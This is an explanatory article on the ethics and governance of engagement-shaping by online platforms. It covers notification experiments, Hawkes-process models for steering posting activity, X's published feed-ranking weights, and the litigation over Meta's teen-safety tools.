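# Steering how much people post and watch online: the ethics and governance of engagement-shaping

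## What it means to steer online activity

Engagement-shaping means trying to change how much the users of an online service post, watch or reply. Social media companies do it routinely through the order of posts in a feed, phone notifications and the default settings for new accounts. Advertisers, governments, researchers and groups of users also do it, with fewer tools.

Work-anniversary notifications on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, show how such a push works. When a member reaches an anniversary, LinkedIn notifies her contacts, but not her, and suggests that they congratulate her. A "Say congrats" button opens a message with the text already filled in. The messages they send bring her back to the site. Tutterow and Saint-Jacques (2019), in *Estimating Network Effects Using Naturally Occurring Peer Notification Queue Counterfactuals*, measured this effect from inside the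 company. LinkedIn spreads the notifications over the month more or less at random, so they could compare members whose contacts were notified in the second week of January 2018 with members whose contacts were notified in the fourth. During the second and third weeks, members in the early group received more messages and viewed more pages, although LinkedIn had sent the notifications only to their contacts.

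### The basic terms

*Engagement* means measured use of a service, such as time spent, sessions, clicks, likes, replies and posts. Tutterow and Saint-Jacques counted pageviews, adding one each time a member visited the site or followed a link to another of its pages. Such counts record only behaviour, so a member who opens six messages out of politeness adds as much to the total as one who enjoys opening them.

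A *notification* is a message that a service sends to a user's phone or inbox, or displays inside the app, to announce something or prompt an action. A *default* is the setting that applies when a user changes nothing. Defaults matter a lot because most people leave them alone. In 2021, Instagram, which Meta owns, launched Take a Break, a tool that reminds users to stop scrolling. For several years, users had to find it and switch it on. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* cites internal documents shown to jurors in August 2026, at a federal trial over claims that Meta had hooked children on its apps. According to those documents, adoption was 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications late at night.

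A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders what each user sees. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a model predicts how likely a user is to click, like, watch or buy each item, and the system places the items with the highest predictions first. The user's reactions then become data for the next predictions. A recommender therefore both responds to users and influences them, which makes it hard to say afterwards whose preference a feed reflects.

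Platforms run *A/B tests* to find out whether a change raises engagement. They assign users at random to two groups, change one thing for one group and compare the outcomes. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) describes a test Twitter ran on push notifications picked by an algorithm. The treatment group received these notifications by default, while the control group never received them. The outcome was the total minutes users spent on the platform.

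Random assignment matters because active members receive more messages and would view more pages anyway. When Tutterow and Saint-Jacques compared LinkedIn members who had received many messages with members who had received few, they overstated the effect of a message roughly threefold in one data set and eightfold in the other. Even randomised tests can mismeasure effects on a social network, because people in the treatment group write to people in the control group. An effect on people who did not receive the intervention is called a *spillover*. Of the 100 LinkedIn tests in 2017 that changed messaging the most, 49 also changed pageviews. For those 49, Tutterow and Saint-Jacques estimated that the standard comparison of treatment and control groups was off by about 16% on average in measuring the net effect.

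### Which activity, and which influence

*Shaping Social Activity by Incentivizing Users* (Farajtabar, Du and colleagues, 2014) sorts online activity by its origin. An event is *exogenous* when something outside the network prompts it, and *endogenous* when a user is responding to what others in the network did. If a platform offers someone credit for posting, the post is exogenous and the replies to it are endogenous. The offer is an *exogenous intervention*, a push from outside the exchange between users. Notifications and recommendations can also be exogenous interventions.

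A platform can use this distinction to increase overall activity by prompting a few people to post and relying on others to respond. In *Steering Social Activity*, Zarezade, De and colleagues (2018) designed an algorithm for this that calculates how strongly to reward a small number of influential users for posting more. They and Farajtabar and colleagues both built mathematical models of how activity spreads and tested them on Twitter data. Farajtabar and colleagues also assumed that platforms act only on the exogenous part and do not interfere directly with the responses. This is a simplification, because a company that ranks the feed decides which friends' posts a user sees and can therefore answer.

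Posting and consuming are separate quantities as well, though one affects the other. Video creators are mostly unpaid, so a platform cannot order more videos from them. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Social Nudges on User-Generated Content for Social Network Platforms*, tested a way round this with 993,676 users of a large video-sharing network. Followers could send a creator a short message asking for more videos, and the platform delivered these messages only to creators in the treatment group. On the day the first message arrived, these creators uploaded 13.21% more videos than the control group, with no change in quality. Viewing of their videos rose by 10.42%. These creators also sent 15.57% more such messages to other people.

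Changing how much people do online also differs from changing what they see or believe. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) randomised whether comments appeared beneath a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, and which side the comments took, in a test reaching around one million US users. In a companion survey experiment, similar opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organisation. Such influence need not increase how much people watch or post, which is the concern of engagement-shaping. In practice the two overlap, because a platform that reorders a feed to keep people watching longer also changes what they watch.

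### The levers and who holds them

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, ranks its feed. Each time a user opens the app, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores each one for that user, and delivers the 10 to 20 with the highest scores. The score combines predictions of several actions, such as how long the user will watch and whether she will like or share the video. The company sets the weight of each prediction to suit its business goals, and staff can promote a particular video by adding a constant to its score. On Facebook, ranking changes in late 2025 raised views of unpaid feed and video posts by 7%, according to Meta's company post *2026* (2026).

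Autoplay starts a video without the user choosing it. Endless scroll gives the feed no last page, so the user never reaches a natural place to stop. The Chinese platform combines the two. A full-screen video plays as soon as the app opens, one swipe loads the next, and a video repeats until the user swipes it away. A typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app and watches about 120 videos for at least five seconds each.

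A streak counts how many days in a row a user has done something, and it resets to zero if the user misses a day. Critics call features like this *addictive design*, a term that has recently appeared in proposals for European Union law.

Notifications reach people who have not opened the app. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), a study of tests at LinkedIn, calls them a powerful tool for bringing back the least-engaged members. In one test, LinkedIn sent new members one or two push notifications in their first week, when many would previously have received none. Average engagement rose, mainly because members at the highest risk of dropping off stayed. Rewards mostly affect how much people post. Zeng and colleagues list money, badges, rankings of contributors and feedback on performance among the methods earlier researchers tried.

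The platform controls all of these levers, and others control some of them. Advertisers pay to place content in front of chosen groups. Creators choose when to post, and Zarezade and colleagues wrote a second algorithm, RedQueen, which chooses posting times to keep a user's latest post near the top of her followers' feeds. Researchers can control a lever during an experiment, as Donati and Song did with comments.

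Governments can influence who may use a service and how it works. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay nearly $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 47 US states (Clausen and Fernandez, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, 2026). The settlement ended the trial over teenage use before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

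Organised users can also steer online activity. On Reddit, the volunteer moderators of communities called subreddits can shape what people post by writing rules that apply while a user is still drafting. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a randomised trial of this tool in 33 subreddits with 97,616 users. The communities that set up many rules saw some of the largest gains in successful contributions, but the tool left the amount of participation about the same.

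### Why platforms want more use

Most large social networks charge their users nothing and sell advertising. Their advertising revenue is the number of impressions, or advertisements seen by users, multiplied by the average price of each. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, of which advertising supplied $63.06 billion, or about 98%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Impressions had risen by 10% in a year and the average price by 14%, which together account for nearly all of the 26% growth in advertising revenue. A company can show more advertisements by finding more users, putting more advertisements into each hour of use, or getting each user to stay longer. Finding more users becomes difficult for a company that already reaches much of the world. In the second quarter, Meta (2026) counted 3.60 billion daily users, only 3%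 more than a year before, while impressions grew by 14%. The average daily user therefore saw roughly a tenth more advertisements, which either longer use or denser advertising could explain. The Chinese platform also takes commissions on virtual gifts and on goods sold through videos, and that income likewise depends on use.

Zuckerberg has disputed the conclusion that critics draw from this, testifying in court that Meta focuses on maximising "value" to users, Egypt Independent reported. Giving users value can also increase use, since people tend to return to a service they find worthwhile. A company also has reason to care about long-term use as well as immediate viewing time. Luo and colleagues note that the Chinese platform ran a campaign against late-night viewing partly because lost sleep can eventually drive users away. But the company still has an incentive to increase use whether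 or not users benefit, and the dispute is about the cases where they don't.

### Steering for the user and against her

Teenagers who set Instagram's Take a Break reminders are asking to be interrupted, and the reminders work by lowering their engagement. Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, wrote in 2021 that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. According to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, former Meta data scientist George Volichenko told the jury in 2026 that Instagram had considered turning the tool on for everyone but refused because doing so would hurt its core metrics. Volichenko was a witness for one side, and he also agreed that Meta's published figure had been accurate. Meta has since turned the reminder on by default in its accounts for under-18s.

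A platform can also send notifications solely to increase usage. Plaintiffs suing Meta allege that it used location data to send notifications to students during school hours, a practice known inside the company as "school blasts", according to a summary by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025). Meta denies the claims in the lawsuits over teenage use. If the allegation is true, the technique is almost the same as that of a break reminder, since both are short messages timed for their effect. But the teenager asked for the reminder, while the school notification would have arrived when she had good reason to be doing something else.

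Well-intentioned steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In the spring of 2022, the Chinese platform ran a campaign against late-night viewing, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small constant to the scores of these videos for a random tenth of its users, and it removed the boost for each user once one video had appeared. Luo and colleagues found that late-night use among these users rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and that the rise outlasted the campaign by weeks. Their explanation is that some viewers liked seeing the celebrities, and the recommender responded by showing them more celebrity videos. They regard the change as a better match between the feed and what these viewers had wanted all along, although the campaign failed at its stated purpose.

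Judging a case like this one means answering three questions. Do users want the result, and does their behaviour show it? Do the methods respect users, including people like the LinkedIn member, who never saw the prompt that brought her back? And who may decide how much other people post and watch: the company that runs the feed, the users themselves, an outside group with something to promote, or a legislature?

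## How an outside push spreads through a network

When a company pays a user to post, it also gets whatever activity the post prompts from other people. The total depends on who follows whom and how readily they react. In 2014, Farajtabar and colleagues used the Hawkes process, a mathematical model of events that make further events more likely, to predict that total. Researchers had already compared this pattern in social activity to earthquakes and epidemics.

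### The Hawkes process

In a Hawkes process, each user has a rate of action that changes over time. A rate of two posts an hour means two on average, at random times. The external part of the rate covers what the user does on her own initiative or because of an outside push, such as a payment. The rest comes from other users. Whenever someone she follows acts, her rate jumps by a fixed amount and then decays back. If several people act in quick succession, the jumps add up.

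In symbols, the rate of user u at time t is

λᵤ(t) = λᵤ⁰ + Σ aᵤᵥ e^(−ω(t − s))

The first term, λᵤ⁰, is the external rate. The sum runs over every past action, each taken by some user v at a time s. The number aᵤᵥ is the jump in u's rate when v acts, and is zero if u does not follow v. The number ω sets how fast the jump decays. For Twitter data from 2009, Farajtabar and colleagues settled on a value of 0.1 per minute, at which a jump loses nearly two-thirds of its size in ten minutes.

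Dividing the jump by the decay rate gives the average number of actions that one action by v directly triggers in u. For example, a jump of 0.04 actions per minute that decays at a rate of 0.1 per minute yields 0.4 actions. The averages for every pair of users form a matrix, Γ, with a row for each user who responds and a column for each user who triggers the response.

### From one action to the total

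The matrix makes it possible to count responses generation by generation. Let λ⁰ be the list of all users' external rates. These actions are generation zero. They trigger direct responses at the rates Γλ⁰, those responses trigger others at the rates Γ²λ⁰, and so on. In the long run, the expected rates of all activity, μ, are the sum of every generation:

μ = λ⁰ + Γλ⁰ + Γ²λ⁰ + … = (I + Γ + Γ² + …)λ⁰

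Here I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The series in brackets is the matrix version of 1 + r + r² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − r) when r is between 0 and 1. Multiplying the series by (I − Γ) cancels every term except the first, so

μ = (I − Γ)⁻¹λ⁰

The sum is finite only if the generations eventually shrink. This depends on the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which is the factor by which each generation eventually grows or shrinks. The responses to any push die out if the spectral radius is below 1, but if it is 1 or above, the sum is not finite and activity in the model never settles.

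The effect of a push depends heavily on who receives it. Suppose that in a network of three users, each action by user 1 triggers 0.4 actions by user 2 and 0.4 by user 3. Each action by user 2 or 3 triggers 0.2 actions by the other, and neither affects user 1. The table follows one extra prompted action through the generations.

| Generation | If user 1 is prompted | If user 2 is prompted |
|---|---|---|
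| The prompted action | 1 | 1 |
| First responses | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| All later ones | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.25 |

The total is the *amplification factor*, the average number of actions that result from one externally prompted action, including that action. For user 1 it is 2.0, and half of those actions come from people nobody prompted, which raises a question of consent. For user 2 it is 1.25. The spectral radius is 0.2 in both cases because it is a property of the whole network. We can infer from it that the responses will die out, but not how many actions a particular prompt will produce.

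If everyone in a group is alike, the matrix can be replaced by a single number, the branching ratio, which is the average number of direct responses to each action. If this ratio is n, the amplification factor is 1/(1 − n). A ratio of 0.5 doubles a push, 0.8 multiplies it by five and 0.9 by ten. When the ratio is near 1, a small error in measuring it therefore leads to a large error in the predicted result.

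The steady state takes time to arrive, and a campaign may end before it does. Farajtabar and colleagues therefore also derived the expected rates at any moment t after the push begins:

μ(t) = [e^((A − ωI)t) + ω(A − ωI)⁻¹(e^((A − ωI)t) − I)]λ⁰

Here A is the matrix of jumps aᵤᵥ. As t grows, the exponential terms vanish and the formula reduces to the steady-state result. A company can use the formula to ask whom to encourage now so that, a month from now, a group of users will use a product twice a week.

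### The planner's problem

Earlier research on "influence maximisation" looked for the people whose adoption of a product would set off the most further adoptions. It usually treated each person as having adopted or not. Farajtabar and colleagues wanted to control how often people use something, and to calculate how much encouragement each user should get. Their planner chooses the external rates λ⁰ that maximise a utility, U(μ(t)), which is a score for the resulting pattern of activity. Each unit of external activity has a price, and the total cost must stay within a budget. They worked out four versions:

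- **Capped maximum.** The planner maximises total activity, but counts each user's activity only up to a cap, because people have limited attention.
- **Raising the least active.** The score is the activity of the least active user.
- **Hitting a target.** The planner sets a desired level for each user or group and minimises the squared distance from it.
- **Evening out.** The score is an entropy measure that rewards similar levels of activity across users.

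All four scores are concave, so a search can't get stuck on a plan that beats similar plans but isn't the best overall. A computer can therefore find the best plan efficiently, even for tens of thousands of users.

The planner's goal affects who gets the money. Suppose the three users above start with no activity and the planner can buy one prompted action an hour at the same price from anyone. To maximise the total, she spends everything on user 1. The users then act 1, 0.5 and 0.5 times an hour, for a total of 2. To raise the least active user as far as possible, she buys about 0.56 actions an hour from user 1 and 0.22 from each of the others. All three then act about 0.56 times an hour, but the total falls to 1.67. The cap also affects who gets the money. Without one, a planner who cares only about the total spends her whole budget on the user with the highest amplification factor for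 the price, however often that user would then have to post.

### RedQueen: when to post

A plan of this kind fixes the encouragement in advance, whereas two later algorithms adjust it as events arrive. *RedQueen* (Zarezade, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2016) is designed for a single user who wants followers to notice her posts. It measures her visibility by the rank of her latest post in a follower's feed, which is the number of posts by others above it. If the feed runs from newest to oldest, the rank rises by one whenever someone else posts and drops to zero when she does.

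They chose rank over likes or replies because reactions also depend on a post's content and wording and on its author's influence, which makes the effect of timing hard to isolate. Rank can be calculated from a recording of the feed, for any posting schedule, without running an experiment.

RedQueen balances two costs, one that grows with the square of the rank and one that grows with the square of the posting rate. The best posting rate then follows a simple linear rule:

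u(t) = √(s/q) · r(t)

Here r(t) is the current rank, s is how much visibility matters at that time (more when the follower is likely to be online, for instance) and q is the penalty on posting. If √(s/q) is 0.1 per hour, a user posts at a rate of once every two hours when five newer posts are above her latest one, and twice an hour when twenty are. For several followers, the algorithm adds up the rates. It draws a random waiting time whenever someone else's post arrives, and the user posts when the first of these waits runs out. She doesn't need to forecast what other people will do.

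### Cheshire: whom to prompt, and when

Zarezade, De and colleagues (2017), in *CHESHIRE*, moved from the single user to the whole site. Their algorithm decides which user to pay for an extra post and at what moment, so as to draw the most unpaid activity from everyone else. Its score rewards the square of users' unpaid rates of action and subtracts a cost for the square of the paid rates. The best rates of payment are again linear, this time in the current activity of the network:

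u(t) = k(t) + K(t)λ(t)

The list λ(t) holds every user's current rate of unpaid action. The coefficients k(t) and K(t) depend on who influences whom, the price of prompting each user and the time left in the campaign. The algorithm calculates them once, before the campaign starts, by working backwards from the end date. It then plans the next paid post and revises the plan if an unpaid post arrives first.

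No entry in K(t) is negative, so the algorithm prompts more as the network becomes busier. This is because the squared reward makes an extra boost worth more when activity is already high.

### What the Twitter experiments tested

Farajtabar and colleagues used public tweets that 60,000 people posted between January and September 2009. They recorded each use of link-shortening services such as Bitly and TinyURL, about 7.5 million in all, and ran most of their tests on 2,241 active users. When the goal was to maximize activity under a cap, the model predicted 11% more activity from their plan, or about 34,560 extra uses a month, than from the best simple rule, which divided the budget according to how many connections each user had. Their plan for raising the activity of the least active user did about twice as well as the next-best method.

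Live interventions were too difficult to arrange, so the researchers tested the plans on the data they already had. They cut the eight months into 50 five-day windows and fitted the model to one window at a time. They then ranked the other 49 windows by how closely the external rates resembled the plan, and again by how well the resulting activity met the goal. The two rankings agreed more often for their method than for the simple rules, which shows that the model has some predictive power. But nobody had paid users to act in any of those windows, so the test could not show how people respond to a payment.

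To test the RedQueen algorithm, Zarezade and colleagues picked 2,000 Twitter users at random and rebuilt their followers' feeds for July and August 2009. They inserted posts at the times the algorithm chose, keeping the number of posts within 10% of what each user had published. On average, the latest post ranked at 0.28 times its real position and spent 3.5 times as long at the top. RedQueen improved the average rank for every user in the sample and beat the best earlier method by a wide margin. Even so, for one user they examined closely, the average rank improved from 698 to 389, which still left hundreds of newer posts above hers.

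They tested Cheshire on tweets about five events, including the 2015 British election and the promotion of the television series *Game of Thrones*. The networks were small, with 231 to 1,059 users. After estimating from the tweets how strongly users influenced one another, they simulated 20 campaigns for each method. Cheshire produced up to 100% to 400% more posts than the second-best method on the same budget. The comparison included the 2014 method, a 2016 successor that revises its plan in stages, and rules that favoured well-connected users.

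In an artificial network of 64 users, about 3,600 paid actions raised the number of unpaid ones from about 4,800 to 96,000, or about 25 extra for each paid action. The researchers set the strength of influence between users at random, so this figure is not evidence about real people. The simulations based on tweets have a related weakness. Cheshire calculates the best policy for a Hawkes process and is then tested on one, so its success shows only that it exploits the model better than competing methods do. Zarezade and colleagues themselves called for a trial with real interventions.

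One experiment in this line of research involved live users. Farajtabar, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Mitigation via Point Process Based Intervention*, ran five Twitter accounts that posted about machine learning. Over two months in late 2016, the accounts gained a network of 1,894 users, whose retweets supplied the data for the model. Two accounts then stood in for a source of fake news and kept posting at random times. An algorithm scheduled posts from the other three to try to reach people who saw posts from the first two. It updated the schedule every 12 hours based on the latest retweets.

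Each scheduling method ran for ten such periods, or five days. The new algorithm beat random timing, the 2016 method and a rule based on network position, reducing the gap between the two kinds of exposure to about 2.6 posts per user. Five days is little time to tell whether a method did better because of its schedule or because Twitter was busier that week. The accounts posted no fake news, and the researchers controlled only their own posts, so the experiment did not test whether paying other people to post sets off a cascade. Retweets from outside the network sometimes outnumbered those from inside it, because hashtags carried the posts to people who followed none of the five accounts. Farajtabar and colleagues called the result a proof of concept.

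### Influence or coincidence

All these methods use the timing of past actions to estimate how strongly each user influences the others. If Ben often posts shortly after Ana, the model estimates that Ana has a large influence on him. But both may be reacting to the same football match, or may be awake at the same hours. The 2014 model makes this problem worse because it treats external rates as constant within each window, so the daily rise and fall of activity looks like influence.

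The resulting error can be large, as it was when researchers compared LinkedIn members who had received many messages with those who had received few. The amplification formula magnifies the error. If a group's true branching ratio is 0.4 but coincidence makes it look like 0.8, the estimated amplification factor is 5 instead of 1.67.

A randomised experiment avoids much of this problem, and platforms have begun to combine experiments with the Hawkes model. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing features that encourage people to share videos and other content. The method uses the platform's records of which share led to which view, rather than guessing influence from timing. It first counts the views that come directly from shares by people who found the content for themselves. It then estimates q,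 the average number of further views each shared view generates through resharing. Multiplying the direct views by 1/(1 − q), the one-group amplification factor, gives the total over all rounds of sharing. The factor is calculated separately for the treatment and control groups.

On a large social network, Cheng and colleagues used the method to evaluate a redesigned interface meant to encourage sharing. The standard comparison of the two groups showed a 0.293% gain in views from sharing, too small to distinguish from chance. Counting every round of amplification nearly doubled the estimate, to a still small but statistically significant 0.548%, and the company launched the design for everyone. The proof that the method works assumes that q is the same for all users and content, but in simulations the method stayed nearly unbiased when q varied.

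### Fatigue, crowding out and paid posts

In the 2014 model and in Cheshire, influence is never negative. One person's post can prompt another to act or have no effect on her, but it can't make her less active by annoying her, tiring her or taking up time she would have spent answering someone else. The effect is also proportional, so the hundredth prompt works as well as the first. The cap in the 2014 plan doesn't represent fatigue, because it only stops the planner from earning credit for activity above a user's limit. In the model, the user still carries on past that limit and her followers still respond.

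If people have a fixed amount of time for a site, some responses to a paid post will replace responses to other posts. The amplification factor includes the new responses but not the lost ones. A company that wants more activity overall would be paying partly to shift activity from other posts.

Crowding out is easiest to see in the RedQueen algorithm, where every post that moves one user to the top pushes someone else down. Zarezade and colleagues assumed that only one person uses the algorithm, and left competition between several users to future work. If competing users all ran it, each one's posts would make the others post more often.

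Cheshire also assumes that followers respond to a paid post exactly as they do to an unpaid one. Zarezade and colleagues defended this as reasonable in some settings because people often can't tell when an influential user is being paid. The forecast may therefore depend on keeping the payment hidden. If disclosure makes followers less responsive, the planner needs a second, weaker set of influences for paid posts. The mathematics allows for a second set, but someone would have to measure it.

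### When the platform ranks the feed

RedQueen's simple rule depends on feeds that run from newest to oldest. In 2016, Zarezade and colleagues wrote that Twitter and Weibo, a Chinese social network, sorted posts this way by default. By 2018, when the expanded version of the paper appeared, Twitter only offered this order as an option. In a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement, posting again doesn't guarantee a place at the top, and the user can't see the rule that decides where her posts appear. The method could in principle handle other rankings, but only if the user knew or could reconstruct the ranking rule.

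Ranking causes a deeper problem for the 2014 model, which takes users' influence on one another as given. A company that ranks the feed can change that influence, and so change the entries of Γ. Suppose the company showed user 1's posts more prominently in the three-user network, so that each post triggered 0.6 actions in each follower instead of 0.4. User 1's amplification factor would rise from 2.0 to 2.5 without any extra payment.

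Recent work in control theory adds the ranking system to the model. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the recommender, the users and the creators as three linked systems, each with an internal state that the others' behaviour changes. Recommendations can shift what users like, and creators move towards the formats that earn the most engagement. Measurements of influence taken before a campaign may therefore be out of date by its end, because the campaign has changed what people see and what creators make.

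The rules for RedQueen and Cheshire are simple because they assume that influence decays exponentially, so a single number per user summarises everything in the past that still matters. Real influence may fade more slowly, and Zarezade and colleagues acknowledged that a different decay curve can sometimes predict behaviour better. A complete theory of control for Hawkes processes in general remains an open challenge, according to *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Hawkes Jump-Diffusions* (2026).

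### Choosing what to maximise

Better estimates and models would help a planner predict the effects of a push more accurately, but she would still have to decide which result to aim for. She makes that decision when she writes down the utility function, before the calculation starts. Maximising total activity favours people whose posts draw many responses. Raising the activity of the least active user means pushing hardest, directly or through friends, on the people who have so far shown the least interest in taking part. Some of them may be shy newcomers who would welcome the encouragement and others may prefer to read, but the model assigns both the same low rate of action.

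Researchers sometimes choose an objective for mathematical convenience. Zarezade and colleagues used squared rewards and costs in Cheshire because these made the equations solvable. As a result, if total activity and the weights are the same, a site with one very busy user and one silent user scores higher than a site with two moderately busy users, a ranking few people would choose as a principle for a community.

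All of these utilities count only actions, so an angry reply counts as much as a kind one. The budget includes what the planner spends but not the time of the people who respond. De Pasquale and colleagues show that a designer can add other aims, such as varied recommendations for users or a fair share of attention for creators, and can pursue them over a long period instead of enforcing them at every step. They argue that this may also help the platform in the long run by keeping creators and satisfied users from leaving. Someone still has to decide how much each aim should count. The target in the 2014 framework can also be set below current use, and the same equation would then help a platform work out how far to cut its notifications.

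## Engagement as a target, and how far it can be moved

X (formerly Twitter) expresses the objective of its feed ranking as a list of weights, which set how much each kind of response, such as a like or a reply, counts. In August 2026, X published the weights it was using, some of which it has since changed. Outsiders can therefore follow most of the steps from predicting a user's behaviour to ranking posts. The weights show which responses X is trying to get, but only experiments can show whether changing a feed makes people use a service more. The effects found in experiments range from a fraction of one percent to about a fifth.

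### How X orders a feed

X's For You feed combines posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't. X (2026) describes the procedure in the notes to its public code.

The system first collects candidate posts. Those from followed accounts come from a store of recent posts. To find posts by strangers, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. It measures a match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the entries stood for comedy and drama, a user at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) but only 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9). Real lists are much longer, and their entries rarely have such clear meanings.

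X then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked or muted. A ranking model adapted from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, takes in what the user has liked, replied to and shared. For each remaining post, it estimates the probability of every response X tracks, including likes, replies, shares, mutes and reports. The system multiplies each probability by the weight for that response and adds up the products:

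Score = Σ weightᵢ × P(responseᵢ)

X gives positive weights to the responses it wants and negative weights to mutes, blocks and reports. After some adjustments, it sorts the posts by score and shows the user the top ones.

A small change to one weight can reverse the order of two posts. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code released in early December 2026, the commentator Mick lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and 5 for sending the post to someone in a direct message. The weight for tapping "not interested" moved from −53.07 in early November to −55.72, while the weight for a like stayed the same. The table applies these weights to two posts competing for the same user's attention, using invented probabilities and rounded points.

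| Response | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: points | Post B: chance | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 30% | 0.212 | 20% | 0.142 |
| Send in a direct message | 5 | 4% | 0.200 | 1% | 0.050 |
| "Not interested" (November) | −53.07 | 0.5% | −0.265 | 0.1% | −0.053 |
| **Score in November** | | | **0.147** | | **0.139** |
| "Not interested" (December) | −55.72 | 0.5% | −0.279 | 0.1% | −0.056 |
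| **Score in December** | | | **0.134** | | **0.136** |

Post A is the livelier of the two, and more people would share it, but it also annoys more people. It ranks first in November and second in December, although neither the posts nor the user has changed. The gap in score is tiny both times. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that small differences in score can produce large differences in visibility, because people pay most attention to the top of a list.

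### Reading the weights

*X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the August weights in full. Copying a post's link added 20 points, a reply 5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A visit to the author's profile added nothing. A report subtracted 234 points, a mute 58.8 and a block 31.2.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the same code, explains that the weights multiply the chance that one particular viewer will respond in a certain way. The formula doesn't count the responses a post has already received, so some readers were wrong to divide the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have any influence on the score. A one in 10,000 chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.023 points, which a 4.7% chance of a like would offset. According to a comment in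 the code, the weights reflect both how much X values a response and how often it happens, so the list can't be read directly as a ranking of what the company cares about.

Adjustments after the sum also affect the ranking. Posts by strangers keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. If Post A came from a stranger, its November score would fall to 0.110 and it would already rank below Post B. When several posts by one author compete for the same feed, the first keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. X also lifts a few posts by small accounts to around the sixteenth position to learn how people react to them. In August this applied to authors with fewer than 1,000 followers, and by December, according to Mick, the limit was 50,000.

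X can also change a weight for users with a particular relationship. If two users follow each other, the reply weight on each other's original posts rises from 5 to 20. A 10% chance of a reply then adds 2 points instead of 0.5, but a friend's post that the user is unlikely to answer gains almost nothing, so the change favours conversation between friends more than friends' posts in general. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X made a related change to the replies beneath posts in July 2026, when it began to favour those from people the user follows.

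### A target that keeps moving

Between August and December, X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times, from 43.2 to 47.52, 52.272, 53.07 and 55.72. The first two increases were exactly 10% each, which suggests that staff were adjusting it in steps and watching the result. The company has also changed the weight of whole categories of response. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recall in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that Twitter's 2023 release reportedly gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author reacted to it. By August 2026, an ordinary reply had ten times the weight of a like.

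Time spent looking at a post has become part of the target too. The 2023 formula appeared to leave it out, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed the omission, arguing that rewarding such passive signals promotes trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. The August 2026 weights include 0.004 points for each second of predicted viewing time. Thirty seconds would add 0.12 points, slightly more than a 20% chance of a like. In October, Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). People may look at a post for a long time because they are absorbed, confused or disgusted, so better predictions of viewing time won't necessarily favour posts that people are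 glad to have read.

People who post also respond to the weights. If replies increase a post's reach, they have a reason to ask for them. Mick describes labels that X now attaches to posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, a post labelled as reply bait gets no points for predicted replies. The public code omits the last switch needed to apply this rule, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule is active.

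Such gaps limit how much anyone can learn from published code. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards through roughly 615,000 lines of X's 2025 release, from the finished feed to the parts that produce it. They found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has since published the weights, filling one of the largest gaps, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

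A company can measure all of these targets within minutes. De Pasquale and colleagues note that researchers have tried to optimise for long-term satisfaction or for whether users stay, but that the data are sparse and arrive late. The quick measurements are also biased, because people click more on whatever appears at the top and can't click on posts they never saw. A model trained on past clicks therefore partly learns the effects of earlier rankings.

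### Deciding whether to send a notification

A notification can bring someone back, but it can also annoy her enough to turn notifications off or delete the app, and the company then loses a way to reach her.

A sending rule has to weigh these two possibilities. Suppose the chance that a user visits today is p₁ if the company sends a notification and p₀ if it doesn't. Let q be the extra chance that the notification makes her switch notifications off, and L the number of future visits the company would lose as a result. If only visits count, the company should send when

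p₁ − p₀ > q × L

Suppose q is one in a thousand and L is 30 visits, so each notification carries an expected loss of 0.03 visits. For someone who has drifted away, a notification might raise the chance of a visit from 5% to 10%. That gain of 0.05 exceeds the expected loss, so the company should send it. For someone who opens the app nearly every day, the chance might rise only from 90% to 91%. That gain of 0.01 is smaller than the expected loss, so the company should not send the notification, even though she is probably more likely to tap it than the person who drifted away.

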